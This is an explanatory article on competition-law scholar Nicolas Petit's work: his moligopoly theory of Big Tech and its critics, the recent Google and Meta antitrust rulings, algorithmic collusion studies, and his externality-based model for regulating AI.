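# Nicolas Petit on Big Tech, models of AI regulation and the EU AI Act

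## Nicolas Petit's career and the debates behind the work

Nicolas Petit is a professor of competition law at the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate university in Florence. He writes about how competition law should treat the largest technology firms and how law should respond to artificial intelligence. He coined the word "moligopoly" for tech giants that hold monopolies in some markets but still compete with one another. He and Jerome De Cooman proposed choosing the legal response to an AI system based on the kind of side effect it has on other people. He and Marco Almada argued that the EU's AI Act combines two legal traditions that fit together badly.

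Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, is the law against cartels, abuse of market power and mergers that harm competition. A firm has market power when it can profitably hold its price above the competitive level or let quality slip. A monopoly is a market with one seller and no close substitute. An oligopoly has a few sellers, each large enough that the others have to take its actions into account.

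### From Liège to Florence

Petit began by studying oligopolies, markets with few sellers, where prices can stay high even though the sellers never agree on anything. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Evidence in Oligopoly Settings*, a set of conference slides (Petit, 2013), gives the example of three firms that each have 33% of the market and charge 100. If one cuts its price to 90 and the other two match it at once, each still has a third of the market but now sells at 90. All three can work this out in advance, so none of them cuts its price. The outcome resembles a cartel, but a ban on agreements doesn't cover it because the firms never made one.

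Petit's doctoral thesis, at the University of Liège in Belgium, dealt with what European law could do about this. Petit (2007), the thesis published as *Oligopoles, collusion tacite et droit communautaire de la concurrence*, takes four conditions for tacit collusion from game theory. The firms must share an understanding of the terms, be able to detect a firm that departs from them, and have a way to punish it, and no customer or would-be competitor may disrupt the arrangement from outside. Petit lists innovation and contact between the same firms in several markets among the market features that affect these conditions. Both are conspicuous in Big Tech, the handful of firms such as Google, Amazon and Apple that run the main digital platforms, so the thesis is more closely related to his later work than its date suggests.

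In *Re-Pricing Through Disruption in Oligopolies with Tacit Collusion*, Petit treats disruption as an external force that can push a colluding oligopoly back to competitive prices. He would leave tacit collusion itself lawful but condemn certain tactics that colluding firms adopt when disruption threatens them. His theory of Big Tech starts from the same idea, that forces outside a large firm's market may discipline it.

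According to Petit's *Curriculum Vitae*, he received his doctorate from Liège in 2007, worked until 2009 as an associate in the Brussels office of Howrey, a US law firm, and was full professor at Liège from 2009 to 2019. Other biographies differ. *Nicolas Petit*, a profile from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), dates the Liège professorship from 2007 to 2020. The title page of the 2007 book supports the later start, since Petit was then a *chargé de cours*, a rank below full professor. From 2014 to 2020 he was also an assessor at the Belgian competition authority, a post ICLE describes as that of a part-time judge. He was a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, from 2018 to 2020. He took up the EUI chair in 2020 and became head of its law department in 2023. He has also been a visiting professor at George Mason University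 in Virginia, where, according to Antonin Scalia Law School's *Nicolas Petit*, he teaches a course comparing how different jurisdictions regulate digital platforms.

Petit was a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), whose *Draft Ethics Guidelines* lists him under the University of Liège. The European University Institute's *Nicolas Petit* page dates his membership from 2017, which cannot be right because the European Commission (2018) called for applications on 9 March 2018 and set the first meeting for 27 June. The group of 52 wrote ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, 33 policy recommendations and a self-assessment checklist for developers. Its mandate ended in July 2020. The European Commission credits the seven requirements with guiding its later steps towards legislation, so the group's work helped prepare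 for the AI Act, which Petit later criticised.

### The Dynamic Competition Initiative

In 2022 Petit co-founded the Dynamic Competition Initiative (DCI), a research collaboration between the EUI and the University of California, Berkeley. Its members study dynamic competition, which Petit, Unekbas and colleagues define as competition to change the basis of competition, often through new technology. In static competition, firms compete on price and output with existing products. The consulting firm BRG's notice about the July 2022 launch panel, *Dynamic Competition Initiative* (2022), lists Berkeley, the EUI and VU Amsterdam as supporters.

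The network now has an annual conference and a journal, as academic schools usually do. It held its third annual conference in Florence in April 2026. In the announcement, the European University Institute's *Dynamic Competition* (2026), the organisers conceded that the definition and measurement of dynamic competition remain somewhat ambiguous in practice. About two weeks earlier, Petit and David Teece, a Berkeley professor who chairs BRG, had launched the journal, according to the Berkeley Policy Institute's *Launch of the Journal of Dynamic Competition* (2026).

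Published information about the initiative's funding is incomplete. WavesBlog (2024), a competition-law blog, said that a consultancy openly pays part of the Florence initiative's costs, but did not name it. At Berkeley, the institute's *Program on Technology Leadership and US Competitiveness*, which includes the DCI, has a grant from Qualcomm. A separate Berkeley project, *Competition and Competitiveness in the Digital Economy*, builds on the DCI's work and has a grant from Apple and private donations. The institute does not describe either grant as funding for the DCI itself, and it claims complete editorial independence for both programmes. Petit has reported no conflicts of interest in articles for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. Apple is one of the firms whose market power Petit's book assesses, so a reader of that book may want to know about Apple's grant to the related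 project, although none of this funding is evidence against an argument.

### The quarrel over Big Tech

Petit wrote the moligopoly book while a movement was challenging the antitrust of the previous forty years. Its members call themselves neo-Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, the US Supreme Court justice who attacked the "curse of bigness" a century ago. They believe antitrust exists to keep private power in check, and that high prices are only one symptom of that power.

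Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, made the best-known version of the case as a law student, in "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" (2017). Amazon charged low prices and for years earned little profit, so it passed a test based on prices. Khan looked instead at how the business worked. She argued that pricing below cost was a sensible way to take over a market because investors would fund losses for the sake of growth, although courts had come to assume that rational firms rarely try it. Amazon also ran the marketplace on which its competitors sold, and could see which of their products did well before offering its own. Khan gave the example of Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com. After Quidsi turned down an offer from Amazon, Amazon cut its prices for baby products by up to 30%. Quidsi sold itself to Amazon in 2010, and Amazon later scaled back the discounts. Khan proposed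 either restoring the older, stricter rules on predatory pricing and mergers, or accepting that such platforms are monopolies and regulating them like utilities.

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, put more weight on politics. In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), Wu argued that firms in a concentrated industry can easily organise and get what they want from government, and that concentration causes hardship, which can feed extremism. Wu wanted authorities to resume breaking up large firms, and thought they should have blocked Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

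The opposing position is the consumer-welfare standard, which US courts have applied since the late 1970s. Under this standard, courts decide an antitrust case by whether the conduct leaves buyers worse off, through higher prices, lower output, poorer quality or less innovation. In two articles listed on ProMarket's *Nicolas Petit* page, Petit and Lazar Radic defend the standard as a method more than a set of goals, a way for courts to assess conduct that is ambiguous on its face. A price cut that ruins a rival, for example, may be a step toward overcharging customers later, or it may be exactly what competition is meant to produce. In *Competition Cases Involving Platforms*, Petit also objected to an "antitrust counterrevolution" based on politics instead of economics, and denied that the history of European competition policy offers a model for one.

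Much of the disagreement between Khan and the defenders of consumer welfare is about whether consumers' early gains outweigh their later losses. Parents who bought nappies during the price war gained from it, but they may have lost more afterwards, depending on how far Amazon could raise prices before a competitor entered the market. A court has to forecast that. Wu's argument is harder to answer by weighing consumers' gains and losses, because a firm could always treat its customers well and still have too much influence over a legislature.

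The Schumpeterian view shifts attention from buyers to the firms that may replace established ones. Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, argued in 1942 that the most important competition comes from new products and methods, which destroy established firms, whereas price competition only reduces their margins. Makers of compact cameras, for instance, lost their customers to phones. Portuese (2021), in *Principles of Dynamic Antitrust*, draws the policy conclusion that market power can drive innovation while disruptive innovation keeps market power in check. His publisher was the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. WavesBlog noted in 2024 that nearly all the platform firms that the EU singles out for special rules support the foundation. Petit's position is close to Schumpeter's. He has written that indirect entry, of the kind Schumpeter described, fits the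 average tendencies of digital industries.

Petit and his colleagues deny that this reasoning always leads to leaving big firms alone, and they cite four mergers that authorities challenged on dynamic grounds. In one, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, two makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, hardly competed in existing products. But the US Department of Justice objected because they were the two firms best able to develop the next generation, and the companies abandoned the merger in 2015. In another, Adobe tried to buy the design platform Figma, and the UK authority feared the loss of a future competitor. Figma released a rival to Adobe's Illustrator in 2025, and Petit and his co-authors conclude that events vindicated the authority's provisional findings.

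Petit had earlier taken a different view of that merger. Writing about Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, he cited Adobe/Figma as an example of "very speculative" theories of harm to innovation and as a sign of hostility towards technology mergers. He was discussing the European Commission rather than the UK authority, but both had the same worry about losing a potential innovator. The four cases show that dynamic reasoning can support intervention, but also that the outcome depends heavily on who applies it and when.

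Larry Landman argues, more fundamentally, that authorities cannot adequately analyse firms' capabilities, so they should first identify the future products the firms are trying to make. The equipment merger is a hard case for that advice, because the Department of Justice did not predict a particular product and reasoned from the two companies' know-how, laboratories and money.

### When should law act on a new technology?

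Petit's work on AI relies on the vocabulary of technology law, in which the central term is "externality", borrowed from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who carry it out. Factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing is a negative externality, and the protection that one person's vaccination gives others is a positive one. The factory owner has little reason to consider the neighbours' costs, which gives the law a reason to step in.

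The law can control harmful conduct through rules set in advance, which lawyers call *ex ante* control, or through decisions by courts or authorities after the harm has occurred, which they call *ex post* control. The EU has used both against self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over those of competitors. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for it in 2017 under general competition law, nearly seven years after opening the case. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, explains that the Digital Markets Act now bans the practice in advance for the large platforms that the EU designates as gatekeepers. An advance rule can avoid such a long delay, but lawmakers have to guess what harm it will need to prevent. Bougette, Budzinski and Marty (2025), in *Revisiting Behavioral Merger Remedies in Turbulent Markets*, find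 that merger review, which is also *ex ante*, often fails to anticipate long-term outcomes where technology moves fast.

The precautionary principle holds that grave possible harm justifies action before anyone knows how probable it is. In 2013, for example, the EU restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides on crops that attract bees, while scientists still disagreed about how much damage the chemicals did in the field.

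Even a legislature that wants to act early may fail to, because it is difficult to make and revise law as fast as the technology it governs changes. This is called the pacing problem. For example, the US Stored Communications Act of 1986 let the government obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Storage was expensive then, so a message left on a server for half a year looked abandoned. The same provision later covered webmail accounts, where people keep old emails indefinitely.

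Speed alone would not solve the problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, regulators can change its course easily but know too little about its effects to choose well. By the time they know enough, the technology is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, an early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time congestion and pollution were obvious, whole cities depended on cars.

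The Collingridge dilemma is awkward for believers in precaution, because it places the best moment to act at the point of greatest ignorance. It is no kinder to those who would wait for courts, since a judgment may arrive after the technology has become impossible to remove. Petit and his co-authors take up these problems, and the quarrel over Big Tech, in the following works:

- 2016: Petit, *Technology Giants, the Moligopoly Hypothesis and Holistic Competition*, a first outline of the moligopoly theory.
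- 2017: Petit, *Law and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, an early version of the externality model.
- 2020: Petit, *Big Tech and the Digital Economy*, the book-length case for moligopoly.
- 2020: Petit and De Cooman, *Models of Law and Regulation for AI*, a comparison of ways to regulate AI that includes the externality model.
- 2025: Almada and Petit, *The EU AI Act*, their critique of the Act's design.

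## Moligopoly: tech giants as monopolists and rivals

In 2012, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded that Google had monopoly power in search. Technology journalists, meanwhile, described Google as one of a handful of companies competing fiercely with each other. Petit (2016), in *Technology Giants, the “Moligopoly” Hypothesis and Holistic Competition*, started from this contrast. Antitrust authorities examine one market at a time, and each giant has no serious rival in its home market. Journalists and investors look at the whole company, which competes in many other markets.

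In his later book, *Big Tech and the Digital Economy* (2020), Petit argues that the tech giants are moligopolies. In a passage quoted in Literary Hub's *On Big Tech's Moligopolists, the 21st Century's Robber Barons*, he calls the view that they are simply monopolies "intuitively attractive but analytically wrong".

### What the companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It includes a list of risks to the business, generally in order of importance. For the 2016 paper, Petit read the twenty reports that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft filed for 2012 to 2015 and noted the first three risks in each. Google, Amazon and Microsoft put "intense competition" first every year. Apple put competition second, after the state of the world economy. Facebook's top risks were losing users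 and advertisers, and competition came fifth.

He also checked whom financial analysts regard as these companies' competitors. For each of the five, Hoovers, a business-information service, listed at least one of the other four among the top three competitors. Yet Yahoo Finance put only Google and Facebook in the same industry. Bloomberg listed the other giants less often, and listed Verizon, a telephone company, as a competitor of four of the five.

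A company facing a monopoly charge has a strong incentive to exaggerate its competition. Petit argues that the incentive is weaker in a 10-K annual report, where false statements carry liability and bad news may put off investors. Cernak (2021), an antitrust lawyer who had helped write such disclosures, reviewed Petit's book in *How to Evaluate Alleged Monopolies*. He objected at first that companies list too many risks in order to avoid shareholder lawsuits, but the strength of the book's findings reassured him.

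Four of the five companies gave the same three risks in the same order four years running, and Google changed its list only once. This is less reassuring, because wording that a legal department carries over from last year isn't fresh evidence. The twenty filings are therefore closer to six observations. In *Recalibrating Competition Law*, Monti usefully suggested reading the filings of an admitted monopolist as a check. He proposed 3M, which conceded in a lawsuit that it was one. If 3M also reported fierce competition, such filings couldn't be used to tell a monopolist from any other company.

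In *Are “FANGs” Monopolies?* (2019), a forerunner of the book, Petit tried another test, using revenue and costs. A textbook monopolist has to cut its price for every buyer to sell more. If it sells 10 units at $10 and has to charge $9.50 to sell an eleventh, its revenue rises from $100 to $104.50. The extra $4.50 is the marginal revenue, which falls with each further unit. The monopolist stops expanding when marginal revenue no longer exceeds the cost of making one more unit. Some buyers who would have paid more than that cost go without, which is the classic economic harm of monopoly.

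In the textbook model of monopoly, each extra user brings in less revenue than the one before. Petit examined whether this was true of Facebook, Amazon, Netflix and Google. The companies don't publish marginal revenue, so he divided their yearly revenue by the number of users (for Google, by the number of US searches) and looked at the trend. Revenue and profit per user rose for all four. He concluded that, unlike a textbook monopolist, these companies have no reason to hold back output in the short term.

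But revenue per user can rise for other reasons. Suppose a social network has 100 users who bring in $10 each. A year later it has 110 users and shows everyone more advertisements, so each brings in $12. Most of the extra money comes from the original 100 users, and a monopolist with growing market power would produce the same trend. Petit acknowledges that demand may be rising from year to year. But an ordinary monopolist whose product was becoming more popular could also earn more per customer, so the test doesn't rule out an ordinary monopoly.

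### Why uncertainty might discipline a monopolist

Petit begins his explanation of the giants' behaviour with network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as others join. In the 2019 paper he imagines a social network deciding how many advertisements to show. If it has 3 users and shows a few too many, one leaves, the other two find the network less attractive, and it collapses. A network with 9 users would lose only one user from the same kind of mistake. So a small network can't safely exploit its users, even if it has no direct rival. The company also can't tell when its network has reached critical mass, the size beyond which a network sustains itself, because the threshold varies between users and moves as the company expands. Facebook later profited from the early growth of social networking, much of which MySpace had paid for.

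This argument is strongest before a market tips, when there isn't yet a monopolist to discipline. AOL, the leading US internet provider of the 1990s, enraged its customers by changing its pricing in 1996 but kept growing. Petit takes this as a sign that AOL had passed the dangerous stage. In the book, the pressure on an established monopolist therefore comes mainly from indirect entry, which is Schumpeter's competition from new products. In Petit's example of Microsoft, as Cernak recounts it, the innovators of the 1990s built search engines, social networks and other internet services instead of challenging Windows, and the operating system lost much of its importance.

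Since a company can't know where such a threat will come from, it keeps investing. If Petit is right, tech giants have monopoly profits but not the quiet life that the economist John Hicks called the best of all monopoly profits in 1935.

In *Big Tech & Digital Economy*, slides for a September 2020 talk, Petit lists six features of moligopoly firms: diversification, discontinuity, long-termism, growth, exploration and flexibility. Discontinuities, or sudden changes in technology, can devalue a company's home market, so it diversifies, as Google did into phones and office software. It puts growth ahead of early profit and may wait years for a return, as Amazon did. It explores by paying for research without a set goal. It also needs the flexibility to pursue unexpected opportunities. Amazon, for example, came upon cloud computing by accident, and Netflix did not at first believe in streaming.

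In *Protecting the competitive process, not a competitive structure*, Marty admires this account but draws a less comforting lesson from it. A company with so much data and money may spot threats while they are still small, which earlier technology leaders failed to do. Uncertainty would then burden challengers more than the giant. Monti's simpler explanation of the evidence is that a company operating in many markets may feel pressure in the ones it doesn't dominate and none in the ones it does. Big drug companies depend on a few blockbusters while competing to develop new treatments, and he doubts that technology companies are different enough to need their own rules.

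### The rule for tipped and untipped markets

Petit wants antitrust authorities to concentrate on markets that have already tipped and to stay agnostic about what giants and newcomers do in markets that haven't. In 2016 he had proposed that authorities leave a giant's core market alone as long as the giant kept looking for customers in new markets, but by 2020 he had made the core market the priority. The slides contrast his approach with the European Commission's policy of stepping in before a market tips.

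Petit doesn't want authorities to create direct competitors, even in a tipped market. The book's reasons, which Akman quotes, are that direct entry is very costly for the entrant and that rivalry is wasteful for society when a product gains value with size. Petit's target is instead monopoly rent, the extra profit a company earns because its customers have no alternative.

Web search is a tipped market, where Google's rent is whatever it can charge advertisers above a competitive price. An authority following Petit would presume that a merger with a direct competitor, such as Microsoft's Bing, was harmful. It might also let the businesses on one side of the platform bargain together. In Monti's illustration, French publishers would jointly demand that Google pay for the excerpts it shows. The authority would not cap Google's advertising prices, since Petit rejects direct control of rents.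 Monti finds this approach rather limited for a policy of strict enforcement and thinks regulation may have to supplement it.

Comparison shopping is an example of an untipped market. The Commission fined Google for favouring its own comparison service, but when Monti applies Petit's test to the case, the authority loses. Google extended its power from search into comparison shopping, and it shut out competitors if that was the right market to look at. But the comparison sites didn't threaten Google's search monopoly, and Google still runs its own service, so it didn't enter merely as a cheap way of getting rid of theirs. Cernak reports that Petit also thinks the Commission dismissed too quickly the possibility that the sites had lost business to Amazon and eBay. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024, so European law is stricter than Petit would like. Monti calls Petit's test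 "pretty tough" and would rather let a dominant company defend itself by proving that its conduct was efficient.

The rule also requires someone to decide whether a market has tipped. Marty says this condition still needs a clear definition, and Petit's own account of critical mass explains why it is hard to define. Hovenkamp questions the premise in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly*, where he denies that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google are winner-take-all businesses and argues that they must win on merit or exclude others to dominate. If he is right, some markets tip because of exclusion, and an authority that waits for them to tip misses its best chance to prevent it.

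Petit leaves privacy violations, fake news and hate speech to regulation. More competition could make them worse, because companies fighting for attention may put out more personalised advertising and more sensational falsehoods. Monti largely agrees with him here.

### The case against break-ups

If people benefit from using the same network, splitting it up makes each part less useful, and the market may tip toward one company again. Confining each giant to one line of business also reduces the competitive pressure on them, if much of that pressure comes from the others' expansion. In an interview with Pethokoukis (2020), *5 questions for Nicolas Petit on Big Tech and the digital economy*, Petit said he did not think a break-up would address the public's complaints about privacy and fake news. He called the demand for break-ups partly emotional, a way to punish companies that people are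 angry with.

He also opposed a ban on acquisitions by Big Tech. He said venture capitalists expect two-thirds to three-quarters of the start-ups they fund to end in a sale, so a ban would discourage them from funding new ones. He called Instagram a bad example of the danger of such acquisitions, because Facebook made it much bigger. But nobody knows how large Instagram would have become alone, or what users would have gained if the two had competed. Marty otherwise thinks that dismantling platforms would be costly, but would consider it where one company runs competing services, a description that nearly fits Facebook and Instagram.

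The competition-law blog Chillin'Competition held a symposium on the book in autumn 2020, and nobody there was keen on break-ups. Nazzini, in *Beyond a bananas approach to antitrust*, was the most enthusiastic about Petit's argument, and holds that the law can protect rivalry but can't create it. Andriychuk, in *Moligopoly as the Coexistence of Structural Monopoly with Cognitive Oligopoly*, compared a break-up to capital punishment for companies, though he would keep it in reserve as a threat. He still rejected the book's overall message. He argued that a theory in which a challenger may always appear can be used to excuse almost any monopoly, just as the opposing theory can be used to find one almost anywhere. He thinks the choice between them is political in hard cases.

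Larouche's *The Moligopoly Scenario as a research agenda* makes the most damaging objection to Petit's economic argument. Petit thinks competition among the giants produces enough innovation, so newcomers need no special protection. Larouche replies that newcomers innovate differently because they have no existing revenue to lose. Microsoft had to fit Teams into its range of office software, whereas Zoom could concentrate on video calls. Larouche would therefore keep protecting rivalry in untipped markets too. In the interview with Pethokoukis, Petit cited Zoom as evidence that new companies still enter the market. Both can be right about Zoom, but its success doesn't show how many other companies the giants kept out. Larouche does credit Petit with taking a tougher line than the law does on "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a small one to stop it becoming a competitor.

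The neo-Brandeisians' main objection is about power, and Petit's fullest reply concerns what antitrust can do about it. Critics often blame the law's narrowness on the Chicago School, a group of free-market economists and lawyers whose ideas spread through US courts from the 1970s. In *A Theory of Antitrust Limits*, Petit examined 85 Supreme Court opinions from 1891 to 1921, before that school existed, and found rough versions of the same limits, including a concern for consumers. This is good evidence that the Chicago School didn't invent the limits, but it doesn't establish that they suit today's platforms. Petit says that reform should depend on evidence about the costs of monopoly and of judicial mistakes.

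Tim Wu has since put more weight on economic harm. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Are Big Tech's Regulators 'Cowards'?* (2025), Wu accuses platforms in his latest book of taking money from everyone else without giving net value in return. That sounds a lot like monopoly rent in a tipped market, which Petit also wants to reduce. They disagree about whether reducing it is worth losing some of the benefits of size. The answer depends partly on how long dominance lasts. In City Journal's *Break Up Big Tech*, the economist Luigi Zingales accepts that a better technology will eventually come along, but asks how long that will take and how much damage the companies will do in the meantime.

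### Two American rulings

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, in part by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement. He cited the rise of AI chatbots as a reason for restraint.

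In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC had defined the market as networks for keeping up with friends and family, where Meta's main competitor was Snapchat. Boasberg found that friends' posts took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. They mostly watched videos from strangers, which they could also do on TikTok or YouTube, so he concluded that the FTC had not proved that Meta was still a monopolist. The FTC appealed in January 2026. Google and the Justice Department appealed in the search case at about the same time.

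Petit commented on both cases while they were under way. On Bluesky, Petit (2025) warned that a remedy that looks efficient today may cause distortions later. He asked why the government wanted to break Google up when the law has better ways to punish or compensate. In October he announced a paper arguing that monopoly power had been found "on the wrong side of the bargaining table" in the Google case. He presumably meant that the power lay with companies such as Apple, which Google paid about $20 billion in 2022.

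Any link between the rulings and moligopoly is an inference, but the Meta ruling is the better evidence for the theory. TikTok drew people's attention to something else and so didn't need to copy Facebook's network of friends, which is how Petit expects monopolies to come under attack. But Boasberg used an ordinary method, asking what users treat as substitutes and redrawing the market to match, which supports Monti's view that existing antitrust can cope. The ruling also concerned Meta's power at the time of the trial, so it doesn't settle whether buying Instagram hurt users before TikTok arrived.

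The search case is harder to reconcile with Petit's argument. Google's share of US searches grew from about 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, and Mehta found that during that period Google could raise the price of text advertisements without worrying about competitors. Uncertainty may have kept Google investing, but it did little for advertisers. Chatbots are a good example of a threat from outside the market, but ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Mehta did share Petit's reluctance to break up a company.

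### Pricing algorithms and foundation models

Petit wrote about AI before the book appeared. By 2017 several scholars had predicted that pricing algorithms would make collusion more common, and that sellers would use them to charge each customer the most they would pay. In "Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence: A Research Agenda" (2017), Petit treated these predictions as hypotheses that needed testing, and doubted that algorithms would collude as readily as the literature suggested. His thesis on oligopoly gives some grounds for this doubt. Software can detect and punish a price cut within seconds, but it can't by itself keep new competitors out.

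Later evidence has weakened the case for doubt. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level and punished any program that undercut the others. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software, as one would expect if the software softened competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues got similar results in simulations using the type of model behind chatbots. The petrol study matters most because it concerns real prices, though Assad and colleagues had to infer from pricing patterns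 which stations had adopted the software.

Petit was still sceptical in July 2025, when he joked on Bluesky that legal scholars say Amazon has no rivals while economists say algorithms collude, and that both "can't be true". Both claims can be true, because shops that sell through Amazon may collude with each other even if Amazon has no rival. The joke is odd coming from Petit, whose own theory of moligopoly holds that one company can be a monopolist in one market and an oligopolist in another.

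Petit has said little in public about competition in foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many uses. In March 2025 he linked a new AI feature in WhatsApp to a point in his book that digital markets often tip towards the company with the best user interface. That September, Politico quoted him in an article on the investment in the French AI developer Mistral by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

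His rule has an implication for AI assistants that he has not drawn in those remarks. Petit is lenient towards monopolists that enter young markets such as this one, except when they do so to protect their old market. That exception could apply to Google's promotion of its own assistant, Gemini, through its search engine and phones, because AI assistants plainly threaten its search business in a way that comparison sites did not. If Google used its position in search to shut out rival assistants easily, it could fail Petit's own test. Mehta's ban on exclusive contracts already covers Gemini.

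## When AI needs new law: the externality model

In *Law and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, Petit (2017) asked whether AI and robots need their own rules and institutions, or whether property, contract, liability and the courts are enough. He called these ordinary institutions Hume's three "fundamental laws of nature", after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's argument that society depends on stable possession, transfer by consent and the keeping of promises.

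Petit used liability as his case study. He had set out the problem under Belgian law four months earlier, in slides for a talk in Namur, *Intelligences artificielles* (2016). An injured person could claim from whoever caused the harm, whoever had charge of the thing that caused it, or its manufacturer. Autonomous robots with many uses make such claims harder, because the owner may not really be in charge of the robot and the robot has no normal use for a court to refer to. But manufacturers might also face so many claims for harm they couldn't prevent that they would build only specialised robots. Petit wondered whether the answer was to give them immunity.

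Petit also imagined a farmer whose robot waters the fields at night, and a neighbour who opens a hotel next door. Refitting the robot would cost €5,000 and double glazing the hotel €10,000. If the law protects the guests' sleep, the farmer pays for the refit. If the law lets the farmer carry on, the hotel owner pays the farmer €5,000 to refit the robot, because that is cheaper than double glazing. The farmer refits the robot either way, and the law only determines who pays. This is the Coase theorem, which holds when the parties can bargain easily. When they can't, Petit would put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply.

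This dispute needs no law of robots, because a judge could decide it the same way if the noise came from an old pump. But it is an easy case, because both neighbours know where the noise comes from and what it would cost to stop. Petit also raised the harder question of what to do about the robot's programmers.

In *Models of Law and Regulation for AI* (2020), Petit and De Cooman sorted the existing approaches into four models and found a serious flaw in each. They kept Petit's proposal to match the legal response to the kind of externality an AI system creates, but dropped liability as a separate case study.

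### Four models and their flaws

Lawyers who use the black letter model ask how existing law applies to an AI system. For example, they ask who owns the copyright in a song written by software if courts require an author to be creative. Petit and De Cooman think this model leads to irrelevant law. Lawyers need facts to work on, and when they have no real disputes, they tend to borrow from science fiction. Most science fiction written before 2000 had people driving flying cars by about 2020, and few writers expected driverless cars. If lawyers had changed the law to match, we would now have detailed rules for flying cars and no use for them.

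The example of a law of flying cars doesn't quite fit, because a lawyer who only applied existing law would never have written one. It works better as a warning against legislating early, but Petit and De Cooman want early legislation for the most extreme dangers.

In the emergent model, scholars treat AI as something new and ask whether it needs its own branch of law, such as a "law of drones". The risk is that the new branch would duplicate existing law. In 1996, Judge Frank Easterbrook mocked this kind of specialised field as a "law of the horse". Petit and De Cooman give the example of a robot gardener that causes damage while mowing a lawn. They see no need for a special statute, since ordinary liability rules will do. More generally, they argue that AI imitates people, so rules for AI would mostly copy the rules for people. This argument is weakest where an AI system does something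 that no person could. They also thought that scholars overestimated what AI could do, which was a fairer complaint in 2020 than it is now.

The ethical model relies on principles such as fairness and avoiding harm, many of them taken from medical ethics. It has three problems:

- **Ethics lobbying.** Companies or governments can use a debate about ethics to delay or replace binding law. Critics said this of the EU's ethics guidelines, which came from the expert group on which Petit sat.
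- **Ethical relativism.** People disagree about what is right. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and found three regional clusters of answers.
- **Ethics shopping.** A company can do its research in a country with weak ethical standards and export the resulting system.

Risk regulation is meant to make harm less likely or less severe before it happens. A German government commission, for example, proposed five levels of risk for AI, running from no special rules to a ban, and the EU AI Act also has risk tiers. Petit and De Cooman worry about knee-jerk regulation, an unwarranted use of the precautionary principle after an accident and a public outcry. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, some countries with little exposure to earthquakes decided to give up nuclear power and turned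 to fossil fuels. They expect something similar if an AI autopilot crashes an airliner. Governments might ban such autopilots even if human pilots crash more often, although improving how pilots and machines work together would be better.

Petit and De Cooman don't think either legislators or courts can deal with AI alone. Interest groups can capture legislation. Car insurers, for instance, sell compulsory policies to millions of drivers, who have little bargaining power. If liability for self-driving cars moved to a handful of manufacturers, the insurers would face much stronger customers, so they have a reason to lobby to keep insurance compulsory for drivers. If the law is left to courts, investors don't know in advance who will be liable, and they may put their money into single-purpose machines, whose risks are easier to manage. Petit and De Cooman conclude that some legislation is necessary,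 and their own model is meant to show when.

### Three kinds of externality

Petit and De Cooman count anyone other than the AI system as a third party. This definition is broader than the usual economic one because it includes people whose own AI systems harm them. They distinguish three kinds of externality, each of which can be harmful or beneficial.

| Externality | Properties | How many must hold | Legal response |
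|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Personal, random, rare, endurable | Not cumulative: one can be enough | Courts apply existing law after the event |
| Systemic | Local, predictable, frequent, unsustainable | Not cumulative: one can be enough | Legislators consider rules in advance, and test and assess them |
| Existernality | Global, improbable, unpredictable, terminal | Cumulative: all four | Legislators may act early, without experiments but with expert input |

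Some of these words have unusual meanings. A "local" externality affects a sizeable part of the population, and an "unsustainable" one changes that group's well-being for more than a short time. An "endurable" one doesn't drastically change anyone's quality of life. Sensible people usually dismiss an "improbable" externality as fiction, and they misjudge the timing and likelihood of an "unpredictable" one. A "terminal" externality could end humanity as we know it.

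Petit and De Cooman illustrate a discrete harm with a robot gardener that mistakes the neighbour's cat for a pest and sprays it with pesticide. The neighbour can sue, and the court applies ordinary liability law. A delivery drone that spots a burglar and alerts the police produces a discrete benefit. They leave such cases to the courts because each one is too small to affect society much, and because different courts can try different solutions and learn from one another.

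Job losses from automation are a systemic harm. A legislator might consider a special tax on industries that automate heavily, but would first compare the likely costs and benefits, test the tax in a limited area and measure the results. Japan did something similar in its *Tokku* zones, where manufacturers could test robots on public roads. The authors hope such trials will ease the Collingridge dilemma by letting regulators learn about a technology before it becomes entrenched. But automation also lowers prices and creates new jobs, and the authors admit that calling an externality good or bad is partly a matter of judgment.

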